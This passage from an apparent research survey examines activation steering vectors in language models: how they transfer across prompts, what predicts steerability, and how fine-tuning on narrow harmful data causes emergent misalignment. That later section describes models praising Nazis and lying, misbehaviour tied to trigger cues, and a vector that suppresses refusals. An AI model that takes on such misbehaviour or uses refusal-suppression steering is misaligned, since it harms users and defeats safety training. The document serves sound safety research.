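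The results are quite different in an appendix that uses random vectors as long as v. Adding one moved the output scores 54% to 105% as much as steering had. The paper stresses that replacing v with a random vector moved them further still, and that adding one produced only 0.47 to 0.73 times the shift from replacement. But a replacement is a larger change. If v and the random vector are equally long and at right angles, the distance between them is √2 times the length of either, so length alone would give a ratio of 0.71. All five Qwen ratios are close to that. The Llama ratios are lower, which is some evidence that added vectors disturb that model less than their length would suggest.

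In the most striking result, mean difference and principal component analysis produced sentiment vectors for Llama that pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), yet their sentiment scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The comparison includes no unsteered score, so it doesn't show whether either vector changed the sentiment. Two vectors with no effect would also score alike, so the result is not strong evidence. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, which means the cosine's negative sign is not meaningful.

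In another test on matched and shifted prompts, the difference between v and the perturbed vector reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on matched prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers for those traits. But noisier scores have a larger standard deviation, so dividing by it should make a given difference look smaller.

So the tests do not establish that very different vectors steer alike, though the proof still shows that we can't infer what a vector represents from its effect alone. J's dependence on the prompt is a more practical problem for developers. Two vectors can have identical effects on every quiz question but different effects in conversation, because a direction in the null space of J for the quiz questions may not be in its null space for conversation. Adding quiz questions won't distinguish the vectors unless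 the model responds differently to v₀ on the new questions.

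## How well ordinary steering vectors transfer, and what predicts it

Two vectors that have the same effect on every quiz question can have different effects in conversation, and only experiments can show how often this happens. Most developers use an ordinary mean-difference vector from one kind of prompt, without checking whether it is abstract. Several groups have measured how well such vectors work when the prompts change. The results range from vectors that work almost as well as before to vectors with no visible effect, mostly because the groups changed different things about the prompts.

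### Steerability

In 2024, Tan and colleagues carried out the first large study, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most about traits such as openness, power-seeking or a wish to avoid being shut down. For each dataset, they computed one vector in Llama-2-7b-Chat and another in Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and tested both on held-out questions.

They measured a model's inclination towards the behaviour as

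m = logit(positive answer) − logit(negative answer)

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They recorded m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the averages. The slope of the line is the vector's *steerability*. Here is a small example with invented numbers and three strengths.

| Strength | m, question 1 | m, question 2 | Average |
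|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Slope | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The vector has a steerability of 1, so it works on average, but it pushes question 2 the wrong way.

To measure transfer, Tan and colleagues defined *relative steerability*. Let v_A be the vector from the original prompts, v_B a vector from the changed prompts, and s(v, B) the steerability of v on the changed prompts. Then

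relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)

A value of 1 means the old vector does as well as one made for the new prompts. Two useless vectors could also give 1, or any other number, so the analysis of this ratio left out cases where the steerability was below 0.25. All the vectors for a dataset were also given the same length, because a longer vector would otherwise have looked better.

The changed prompts contained the inserted instructions described earlier. For example, in a dataset on whether the model believes it is being watched, the user's message might begin by telling the model that humans are watching.

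Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy to steer with the changed ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A rank correlation only reflects the order of the datasets, so it would be 1 even if every vector had lost half its effect. Steerability fell on average, especially in Qwen, and a few datasets had results far from what their original steerability predicted.

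The same datasets also tended to be steerable in both models, with a correlation of 0.769 on the original prompts and 0.586 on the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. A developer whose vector doesn't work may therefore gain more from writing different questions or picking a better-defined behaviour than from switching models.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

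More worryingly, even with the original prompts, almost half of the questions in several datasets had a negative slope, like question 2 in the example. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 36 of these datasets with the same Llama model. Steering moved about a third of all samples the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

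Some of this variation between questions comes from surface features. One is the letter effect described earlier, though the favoured letter differed between datasets. It was B in one on accepting a new goal and A in one on self-awareness. Models were also generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No", although Tan and colleagues had balanced these answers too. For many datasets, letters and yes/no answers together explained only a small part of the variation.

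When steering moves m the wrong way, the model may still pick the positive option, as it does if m falls from 5 to 4. But the averages that most papers report can hide a large group of inputs on which steering backfires, and a developer who expects a particular kind of input needs to know whether steering backfires on it.

### From quizzes to realistic questions

Tan and colleagues kept the multiple-choice questions and added text around them. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from the same collection of questions, but tested them on 540 new ones that resembled what users might ask. Half offered a choice, such as whether to follow human instructions exactly or do what the model thinks best. The other half were open-ended questions, such as how leaders should make decisions in a crisis.

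The vectors worked on held-out multiple-choice questions at strengths up to about 2 in the smaller model and 6 in the larger one, but they had no obvious effect on the realistic questions in either model. Hao and colleagues say that a slight upward slope between strengths of −2 and 2 may be a weak signal, but conclude that the method is reliable only in distribution.

This is the developer's situation with the deception vector. The curves are averages over nine behaviours, so one or two vectors that transferred well could disappear in them. Even on multiple-choice questions, the behaviours differed a lot, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in the peak effect. The scoring could also hide an effect. A judge model rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour and how coherent it was, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. If steering strengthened the behaviour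 but slightly damaged the text, the score could stay flat.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked at individual behaviours. They used the vectors that Panickssery and colleagues had published for two Llama 2 models and had three judge models score 918 open-ended answers. People also scored 180 of the answers, and the judge models' scores closely matched theirs.

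| Behaviour | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Increase | +1.60 |
| Refusal | Large increase | −0.13 (indistinguishable from 0) |
| Sycophancy | −0.48 | +1.11 |

The two columns use different scales, so only the signs are comparable. Two of the three vectors did change open-ended text, which contradicts the strongest reading of Hao and colleagues. But the multiple-choice results poorly predicted which two. A developer relying on them would have wrongly kept the refusal vector and wrongly dropped the sycophancy vector.

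Hao and colleagues also tried the reverse shift, using vectors from a single pair of sentences that describe a behaviour and its opposite. These vectors did badly on the multiple-choice questions, although a vector from only one pair is probably noisy regardless of the test.

### Small losses between templates

In April 2026, Nadaf reported much better transfer. The study covered 12 word tasks, such as giving a plural or a capital city, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates in four styles. For antonyms, one template was *The opposite of X is* and another, written like computer code, was *antonym(X) =*. Nadaf computed a vector from each template and tested it on the other seven, which gave 56 pairs per task in each model and 4,032 in total.

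The table gives accuracy in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for the nine tasks on which steering worked at all.

| Task | Same template | Other templates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 0.845 | 0.887 | +0.042 |
| Object colour | 0.357 | 0.365 | +0.008 |
| Antonym | 0.738 | 0.744 | +0.007 |
| First letter | 0.357 | 0.340 | −0.017 |
| Capital city | 0.665 | 0.632 | −0.033 |
| Synonym | 0.357 | 0.316 | −0.041 |
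| Capitalisation | 0.413 | 0.348 | −0.065 |
| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 | −0.099 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 | −0.176 |

The average falls from about 0.61 to 0.56. Only Spanish loses more than ten points, and Nadaf traces that loss to a few source templates that gave weak vectors. Template style made little difference in the same model, where vectors averaged 0.417 on templates of their own style and 0.428 on the others.

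These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nadaf reports the best layer and strength for each test, while a developer has to fix both in advance. The eight templates are also ordinary phrasings. Hao and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find prompts that defeat a vector, and some reversed the steered behaviour, though a user would be unlikely to write them by accident.

### Why these vectors seem less tied to format

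Nadaf calls these function vectors but computed them as mean differences. The format-bound function vectors of Opiełka and colleagues are instead sums of attention head outputs, with nothing subtracted. For each template, Nadaf's positive prompts contained 15 correct examples and the negative prompts contained 15 incorrect ones in the same template, so most of what the template contributed should cancel.

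The test was also easier because every one of Nadaf's templates names its task with a word such as *antonym* or *capital*, so the vector only has to reinforce an instruction already in the prompt. Accuracy without steering correlated with accuracy with steering at 0.73 to 0.87, which also suggests that the vectors built on something the prompt had partly activated. The vectors might lose more accuracy on a template that didn't specify the task.

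Most importantly, none of Nadaf's templates was a multiple-choice question, and switching to that format affected the function vectors of Opiełka and colleagues the most. So the two sets of results don't conflict. Nadaf shows that rewording a request does little harm to a mean-difference vector for a simple task.

### Letters or meanings

Gao and colleagues tested the missing shift directly by changing what the answer letters stood for. Their main dataset, NormBank, describes behaviours in particular settings and labels them taboo, normal or expected. They computed vectors from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that encodes the change in meaning from "taboo" to "expected" should now steer the model towards whichever letter means expected, whereas one that encodes the letter itself should still steer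 it towards C.

Averaged over four models, the vectors mostly steered towards the original letter rather than the intended meaning. With the original letters, they moved the score by 4.63. Under the five other letter assignments, they still moved it by 3.00 to 4.13 towards the old letter. Movement towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, and in two of the five cases steering made the intended answer less likely.

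The result depends on the dataset and the model. A dataset on whether one sentence follows from another gave similar results overall, although the Qwen model followed the meaning on that dataset. With Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, OK or good, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter, however the letters were assigned. Gao and colleagues also kept the letters fixed while computing the vectors, which is the mistake in the toy example at the start. Their experiment shows how much damage this mistake can do in a real model, but not that a vector computed from shuffled letters would fail in the same way.

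They also located the letter effect within the vector. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length carried 96.3% of the effect, and the rest carried 1.0%. When they took the activations from the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any options, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. But removing the letter component did not make the vector follow the meaning any better.

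### Transfer read at a single strength

Some apparent failures of transfer may be due to the steering strength used in the test. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, took vectors from single-turn chat and used them in agents, which call tools over several turns. The usual measure of transfer is the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat, at one strength. Pinto measured both effects over a range of strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio ran from 0.067 to 1.108 depending on the strength. For a vector that suppresses refusals in OLMo-2-7B, it ran from 3.877 down to 0.590. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the ratio was above 1 at some strength and below 1 at another, so the same vector could seem more or less effective in agents than in chat.

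This happens because the effect of steering follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases, and a change of context can shift that curve to higher or lower strengths. The refusal-suppressing vector for Qwen2.5-7B reached half its full effect at a strength of 17.0 in chat and 6.2 in the agent. For Llama, the strengths were 4.8 and 5.9. The fitted curves had nearly the same maximum in both contexts. So a developer who used the chat setting in an agent could steer Qwen much too strongly and Llama slightly too weakly.

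Relative steerability is also a ratio, but it compares slopes over a range of strengths, so it should be less sensitive to the choice of strength than a measurement at a single strength. Tan and colleagues found that the overall pattern of steerability hardly changed when they varied the range. A badly chosen strength can't easily explain the null result of Hao and colleagues either, because they tried strengths from −10 to 10.

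### Performance on the original prompts

The simplest way to predict before deployment whether a vector will transfer is to check how well it works on the prompts it came from. In Nadaf's experiments, a vector's accuracy on its own template correlated with its accuracy on other templates at 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model. The rank correlations that Tan and colleagues found also support this.

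These correlations arise partly because easy tasks do well everywhere. Task identity alone explained 40% to 59% of the variation in transfer. The correlations also concern how well a vector does on the new prompts, not how much of its effect it keeps, so a vector can lose much of its effect and still do better there than others. The shifts tested were also mild. The vectors of Hao and colleagues worked on their own kind of question but showed no effect on realistic ones, and those of Gao and colleagues had their largest effect with the letters they came from. Good results on the original prompts seem close to necessary for transfer, but they are far from sufficient when the format changes.

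### Similar vectors and similar behaviour

One might expect a vector to transfer when it points in nearly the same direction as the vector one would compute from the new prompts. Nadaf found almost no sign of this. Once the task was known, the cosine between the two vectors added at most 0.011 to the share of variance explained. The base Llama model alone produced 4,616 cases in which the cosine was above 0.80 and the accuracy on the new template was still below 0.40, although the source template had worked. (There are only 672 pairs of templates per model, so this figure presumably counts layers separately.)

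Vectors that point in different directions can also perform similarly. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. Vectors for the same dataset performed about equally well on a common test, though their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

The letter component explains how a high cosine can mislead. When Gao and colleagues removed 15.4% of a vector's squared length, the remainder lost nearly all of the letter effect, although its cosine with the original was still √0.846 ≈ 0.92. A small part of a vector can produce most of its effect, and an ordinary cosine gives that part little weight. The weighted cosine that Ying and colleagues used for probes might do better, but Nadaf didn't test it.

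Tan and colleagues tested whether a vector transfers better when the unsteered model already behaves similarly on both kinds of prompt. They found a weak tendency in that direction, with a rank correlation between relative steerability and the difference in unsteered behaviour of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The difference in behaviour predicted the *cosine* between the vectors much better, at −0.63 and −0.86, but neither measure reveals much about transfer.

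Even a weak tendency of this kind is inconvenient, because people usually steer a model when it doesn't behave as they want, for example when a user's instructions push it towards deception. In those cases, its unsteered behaviour differs most from its behaviour on the developer's neutral quiz questions.

### Agreement among the training differences

Other predictors need only the activations from which the developer computed the vector. Every pair of training prompts gives one difference dᵢ, and the vector v is their mean. Braun and colleagues measured how well the individual differences agree with it:

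agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(v, dᵢ)

Suppose three differences are (5, 0), (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their mean is (4.33, 0) and the agreement is 0.87. If they are instead (5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5), the mean still points along the first axis, but it shrinks to (1.67, 0) and the agreement falls to 0.33. In the second case a single question determines the direction, because the differences from the other two cancel out.

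Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement was associated with larger average effects and fewer samples that moved in the wrong direction. Braun and colleagues interpret high agreement as a sign that the model represents the behaviour along one consistent direction. Braun's longer account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), argues that a single direction is too simple for many behaviours, which would explain why more data doesn't make steering reliable for them.

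The thesis also measured how many samples it takes to get a stable vector. For most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs, and the more steerable datasets reached that level with fewer pairs. Hao and colleagues likewise saw little improvement beyond 80 to 100 samples. If a vector's direction is still changing after a few hundred examples, the behaviour is probably a poor target for this method.

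The link between agreement and effect size is partly arithmetic. When differences disagree, their mean is shorter, as in the example, and Braun and colleagues added the mean without rescaling it. A shorter vector has a smaller effect at the same strength, but a developer could compensate by raising α. The link between agreement and wrong-way samples is more informative, because changing the vector's length can't correct a push in the wrong direction.

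### Separation of positive and negative examples

A related idea is that steering should work when the activations for positive and negative examples form two distinct clusters. To test this, Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two means and computed

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

which is the distance between the clusters divided by their typical spread. Datasets with a higher d′ were easier to steer and had fewer wrong-way samples.

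*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, November 2025) reported the opposite conclusion. It tested steering Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and impersonations of famous people. The correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance alone is unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship.

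In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai, in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a strong relationship again. They used six models from three families and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their main measure was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = |v|² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

and it correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall and at 0.69 to 0.82 in the individual models. After they controlled for the dataset or for the layer, the correlation was still 0.74. Agreement among the training differences did nearly as well, at 0.63 to 0.82. They also built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the concept. There, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the true direction, so it may work because it detects whether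 the vector has found the concept at all.

The two studies measured different things, which probably accounts for most of the conflict. Bas and Novak used the raw distance between the means, without dividing by the spread. Suppose one behaviour has a distance of 4 and a total variance of 40, and another has a distance of 2 and a total variance of 2. The first behaviour ranks higher by raw distance, but its SNR is 16/40 = 0.4, compared with 4/2 = 2 for the second. Bas and Novak also observed that larger training sets gave smaller raw distances and better steering.

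They also measured success differently. A judge model scored open-ended answers for the trait, and they used the score itself rather than the change that steering caused, so a trait that the model shows anyway would count as a success. They describe the predictor inconsistently, in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the training texts express the trait. Their null result is therefore weak evidence against scaled measures such as d′ and SNR, but it is a reason to be wary of judging a vector by its raw length.

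Every positive result here comes from multiple-choice questions, and the only test on open-ended answers gave a null result. The difference could be due to the predictor or the format. To find out which, researchers would have to compute SNR for the behaviours studied by Bas and Novak, or score the datasets used by Bhattarai and Alhanai on open-ended answers.

None of these studies tested separation or agreement under a distribution shift either. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability on held-out questions from the same datasets. Separation predicts success on the original prompts, which in turn predicts success on changed ones, but this implies only a weak minimum correlation between separation and success on changed prompts. If the two known correlations are 0.76 and 0.891, the minimum is 0.38. If the second is instead 0.694, the value for Qwen, the correlation could be as low as 0.06.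 The true figure is probably higher than these minimums, but nobody has measured it.

### Reading the answer off early

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes using the logit lens to predict how well steering will work. The logit lens applies a model's final step, which turns activations into scores for tokens, to the activations of an earlier layer. If the correct answer already scores highest at that layer, the concept is in a form that the final step can use. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the accuracy of the logit lens at its best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering in all five models.

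Nadaf found that steering worked in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model even though the logit lens did not reveal the answer at any layer. For capital cities in the base Llama model, steering's best accuracy was 0.880, but the correct answer was among the lens's top ten tokens only 5.6% of the time.

Billa's vectors pushed the model towards one fixed token, such as *Paris*, and worked in late layers, close to the output. Nadaf's had to produce a different answer for each query and worked best in early layers, which left the model twenty or more layers to look up the answer. It makes sense that the logit lens predicts the first kind of steering better. The correlation became strong only after Billa made the concepts uniform. With five tasks that differed in format and number of possible answers, it was 0.18 and not significant. Traits such as honesty have no single correct token, so the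 method doesn't apply to them directly.

### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

A direction that separates positive from negative examples can push the model towards the negative side, as Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) showed in August in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. All the measures of separation rely on the assumption that it will push the model towards the positive side. They computed mean-difference vectors for single attention heads, for five concepts in three models. For one head in Qwen 2.5 14B, the direction ranked a random wealth-seeking answer above a random other answer 97% of the time. But the more of this direction they added, the less the model preferred wealth-seeking answers.

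These inverted vectors have good separation but work backwards on average, so a developer can fix them by changing their sign. Tan and colleagues describe a different problem, in which a vector works on average but steers some inputs the wrong way. Braun and colleagues found that this mostly happens when separation is poor.

Torop and colleagues also found a way to recognise inverted vectors without generating any text. They add the vector at its attention head while the model reads a question, then measure the activations of later heads that also detect the concept. A normal vector shifts these activations towards the concept, while an inverted one shifts them away. Using the average shift, they distinguished 45 inverted vectors from 45 normal ones with 81% accuracy.

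Torop and colleagues searched specifically for the 45 inverted vectors, taking three for each pair of model and concept, so the number doesn't show how common such vectors are. A second experiment suggests that they are common enough to matter. A standard method steers with the heads that best detect a concept, using the same sign for all of them. When the researchers flipped the sign for the heads that their test marked as inverted, results on open-ended answers improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

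In most of the other studies, the vectors act on the whole residual stream, which combines the outputs of many heads, and good separation usually went with effective steering. The risk of inversion is greater when researchers choose individual heads by what they represent, as Opiełka and colleagues do to build concept vectors, because a concept score doesn't show whether adding a head's output will promote the concept or suppress it. Their concept vectors mostly raised the probability of the right answer, so inversion was evidently not the rule for word tasks, but no one has checked heads chosen this way for a trait like deception.

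## When the general vector is also the stronger one

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the more general vector also had the larger effect on its own prompts. In most comparisons so far, the more general vector had the smaller effect. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on harmful examples from one narrow domain also starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. For example, models trained to write insecure code have praised Nazis and lied about facts, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

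### Training a narrow vector

Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned a 48-layer chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions, but about 40% of its answers to general questions were also misaligned. The researchers wanted a model that gave bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on general questions.

Mixing in good advice from other domains didn't produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became misaligned in general. The general misalignment disappeared only with twelve good examples for every bad one, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

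What worked was a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere:

loss = L_medical + λ · KL_other

L_medical is the cross-entropy on the bad medical answers, which is low when the model gives their tokens a high probability. KL_other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and trained models' predictions on good and bad advice in other domains, such as finance. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the KL penalty. The best narrow solution gave bad medical advice 65% of the time and never gave misaligned answers to the general questions.

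The penalty had to be large, because with a smaller λ the rate of general misalignment could also be 0% at first, but it rose when the researchers scaled up the trained parameters. The model had still learned the general direction, but too weakly for it to show. So a control vector that looks narrow at one strength may not be narrow at a higher one.

The researchers trained narrow and general solutions in three forms: a control vector added at layer 24, a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. They found the control vector by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. LoRA adapters are small sets of changes to the model's weights.

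### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues call a solution *efficient* if it reaches a low loss with a small parameter norm, which for a control vector is its length. They scaled each solution to a range of lengths and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions typically needed to be longer to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solutions' lowest loss. So the general vector was better at the medical task, although its training had not been restricted to that task. It also produced more bad answers to medical questions held out of training.

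To measure *stability*, they mixed each solution x with a random direction y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

If x and y have the same length, so does x′. For example, with x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1) and ε = 0.6, x′ is (0.8, 0.6). As ε grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general one in all three forms. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training from a narrow solution, the solution drifted back to the general one.

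Some of these results follow from the set-up. Ordinary training minimises only L_medical, while narrow training also penalises KL_other. If both reach their minimum, the general solution can't have a higher medical loss than the narrow one, whatever the task. Removing the penalty should also cause some drift. The noise test may partly repeat the efficiency result, because noise proportional to a vector's length disturbs a longer vector more. Training a harmless narrow habit with and without the same penalty would be a useful control, showing whether the gaps are as large.

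The set-up doesn't explain why the unrestricted solution is so broad, or why a shorter vector is enough to produce it. One clue is that it changed the model's predictions about twice as much as the narrow solution did, measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions. The researchers suggest that misalignment may lie along a direction with an unusually large effect on later layers. In the toy model of shared and context-specific parts, k would be large here, whereas the truth directions of Ying and colleagues suggested a small k.

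In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found the broad solution hard to avoid. In most of their fine-tunes, a lower loss on the narrow data went with more broad misalignment. They varied the learning schedule while training on risky financial advice to look for a different solution, but found none that was clearly better aligned at a similar loss. Because all the schedules minimised the same loss, this shows only that chance variation in training is unlikely to produce a narrow solution. Changing the objective, as the KL penalty does, can still work. The KL penalty may not be the best method in practice, since *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares it with three other defences and reports the best overall results from interleaving carefully chosen general training examples.

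### The cost of a conditional rule

One proposed explanation for the general solution's lower loss is that a narrow solution has to learn a condition. To give bad advice only on medical questions, a model must correctly judge whether each question is medical, which is unnecessary if it gives bad advice on every topic. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the training answer, so it is very high when that probability is close to zero. A few misjudged questions can therefore outweigh good performance on all the others.

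In this invented example, each question has one bad answer. The conditional rule does better when it detects the topic, but when it doesn't, it gives the bad answer a probability of only 0.01.

| Rule | Probability of the bad answer | Questions misjudged | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bad | 0.90 | – | 0.11 |
| Bad if medical | 0.95 | 0% | 0.05 |
| Bad if medical | 0.95, or 0.01 if misjudged | 5% | 0.28 |

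The conditional rule has the lower loss only if it misjudges fewer than about 1.2% of the questions.

One objection to this explanation is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and when in doubt a model could lean towards "medical" without becoming misaligned about world politics. A model that follows the conditional rule does have to hedge on borderline questions, such as one about jaw pain that might be medical or dental, but hedging raises its loss much less than missing the topic entirely. If both rules otherwise give the bad answer a probability of 0.90, being 95% sure that a question is medical adds only 0.05 to the loss, while missing the topic entirely adds 4.5. The explanation therefore needs either some outright failures to recognise medical questions or a lot of borderline ones.

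Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the two solutions' losses on each question. The narrow solution's extra loss should come mostly from borderline cases like the jaw pain. If it is just as large on questions about blood pressure pills, the explanation is probably wrong.

Another test makes the condition easy to recognise. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained models only on harmful advice, and every prompt asked for the answer inside a particular pair of tags. The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 14B then gave misaligned answers to general questions, with and without that request. The last row comes from Dubiński and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Their cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

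| Training data | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, all with tags | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Extreme sports advice, all with tags | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Risky financial advice, all with tags | 16.25% | 40.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |

With a clear cue, the models learned something conditional, as the explanation predicts. However, the explanation doesn't account for why Saxena's models used the cue. Every training example contained it, so always misbehaving would have given an equally low loss. Perhaps models link a new behaviour to whatever is distinctive about the training prompts, even when nothing in the data requires it. The link was fairly loose, since two rewordings of the request still produced misaligned answers 10% to 11% of the time. In finance, a good deal of misalignment also appeared without the cue. Saxena suggests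 this is because ideas like risk and return are so common in general knowledge.

The mixture with helpful chat differs because always misbehaving would raise the training loss on the chat examples. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. This seems to conflict with the result of Soligo and colleagues, whose model became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. The models and data differ, but the conditional-rule explanation could also explain the gap, since code is easier to tell apart from chat than medical advice is from other advice.

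These cues affected when the model misbehaved, but none of them narrowed the misbehaviour itself, which still appeared on general questions unrelated to medicine or code. The model apparently learned easily to make its misbehaviour depend on context, but restricting it to one kind of behaviour required a large penalty.

### Vectors from filtered topics

In an earlier experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, the same group also got narrower vectors without a penalty. They took aligned and misaligned answers, kept those that mentioned a particular topic, and computed separate mean-difference vectors for gender, medicine and finance. Adding these vectors to the original chat model caused narrower misbehaviour than adding the general vector. The effect was clearest with the gender vector, where every misaligned answer was sexist.

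The topic vectors had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment vector. The researchers warn that their "sexism" vector, for example, may be a general misalignment vector plus a direction for the topic of gender, rather than a separate vector. If the two parts are at right angles, a cosine of 0.8 means the topic part is three quarters as long as the general part. An addition of that size could steer which topic the model misbehaves on without replacing its tendency to misbehave.

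Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also suggests that narrow misbehaviour builds on a general part. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Nadaf used the differences in activations to find a small set of directions for each of four domains, and these sets overlapped far more than random ones would. Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Removing random directions changed nothing.

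The narrow behaviour was still possible under the KL penalty, but it may depend on some of the directions Nadaf removed. One could check by removing those directions from Soligo and colleagues' narrow vector and measuring how much bad medical advice the model still gives.

### Vectors from a single example

A vector can become general even when it is trained on very specific data. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, optimised vectors on a single prompt to make Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B write one particular piece of harmful code. The vectors also made harmful answers much more likely on eight unrelated open-ended questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model used words beginning with "surveil" in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, and in none without steering. The method also needed another vector that suppressed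 refusals, but that vector had much less effect on its own.

The four code vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.217 to 0.374, well above chance in a space of 5,120 dimensions but far from a single shared direction. As with the format-bound function vectors, each vector could contain a modest shared part and a larger part specific to its example.

The effect of steering strength fits this idea. Dunefsky steered with one of the vectors at different strengths and counted words linked to general misbehaviour and words linked to hacking. The general words were most common at lower strengths. At higher strengths, the answers to a question about ruling the world were full of code and talk of hacking. Dunefsky tentatively suggests that the effect of weak steering has to make sense in the context of the question, so only the vector's general part shows, while strong steering overrides the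 context. This was a word count for one vector and one question, but it means that a vector might appear general or specific depending on the strength used to test it.

A control vector trained on one example can produce general misbehaviour, whereas Soligo and colleagues produced narrow misalignment by training adapters repeatedly on very few examples. They used about 4 examples at rank 1, or 15 to 25 at rank 32. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some answered in Mandarin whenever they were misaligned. This difference probably arises because an adapter can respond differently to different inputs and so memorise its examples. A control vector adds the same numbers to every input, so it has much less capacity to memorise them.

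One example is also an unreliable basis for a vector. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports earlier tests of the approach. Some vectors worked on a wide range of inputs, but the results depended heavily on which example the researchers used.

### Doubts about how general the misalignment is

All of this assumes that emergent misalignment is a robust effect and that something like a common direction underlies it. Several studies from 2026 question one or both assumptions.

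Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B but found it brittle. Training on 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to undo the misalignment, and training on risky advice could not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the lengths were matched, the model could become misaligned again. They also saw no strong effect on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, so the misalignment was broad mainly in that it affected answers to innocent questions.

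The size of the effect also varies greatly between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight bad behaviours outside the training domain. The average increase, as a share of the largest increase possible, ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The adapters didn't reach some parts of the Qwen model's unusual architecture, so they may have had little influence on it. The efficiency and stability results come from a single model, and they may not hold for models that barely show the effect.

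In the same study, 68% of pairs of fine-tunes with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. A single misalignment rate therefore gives little information about how a model behaves, and two vectors that both count as "generally misaligned" may change quite different behaviours.

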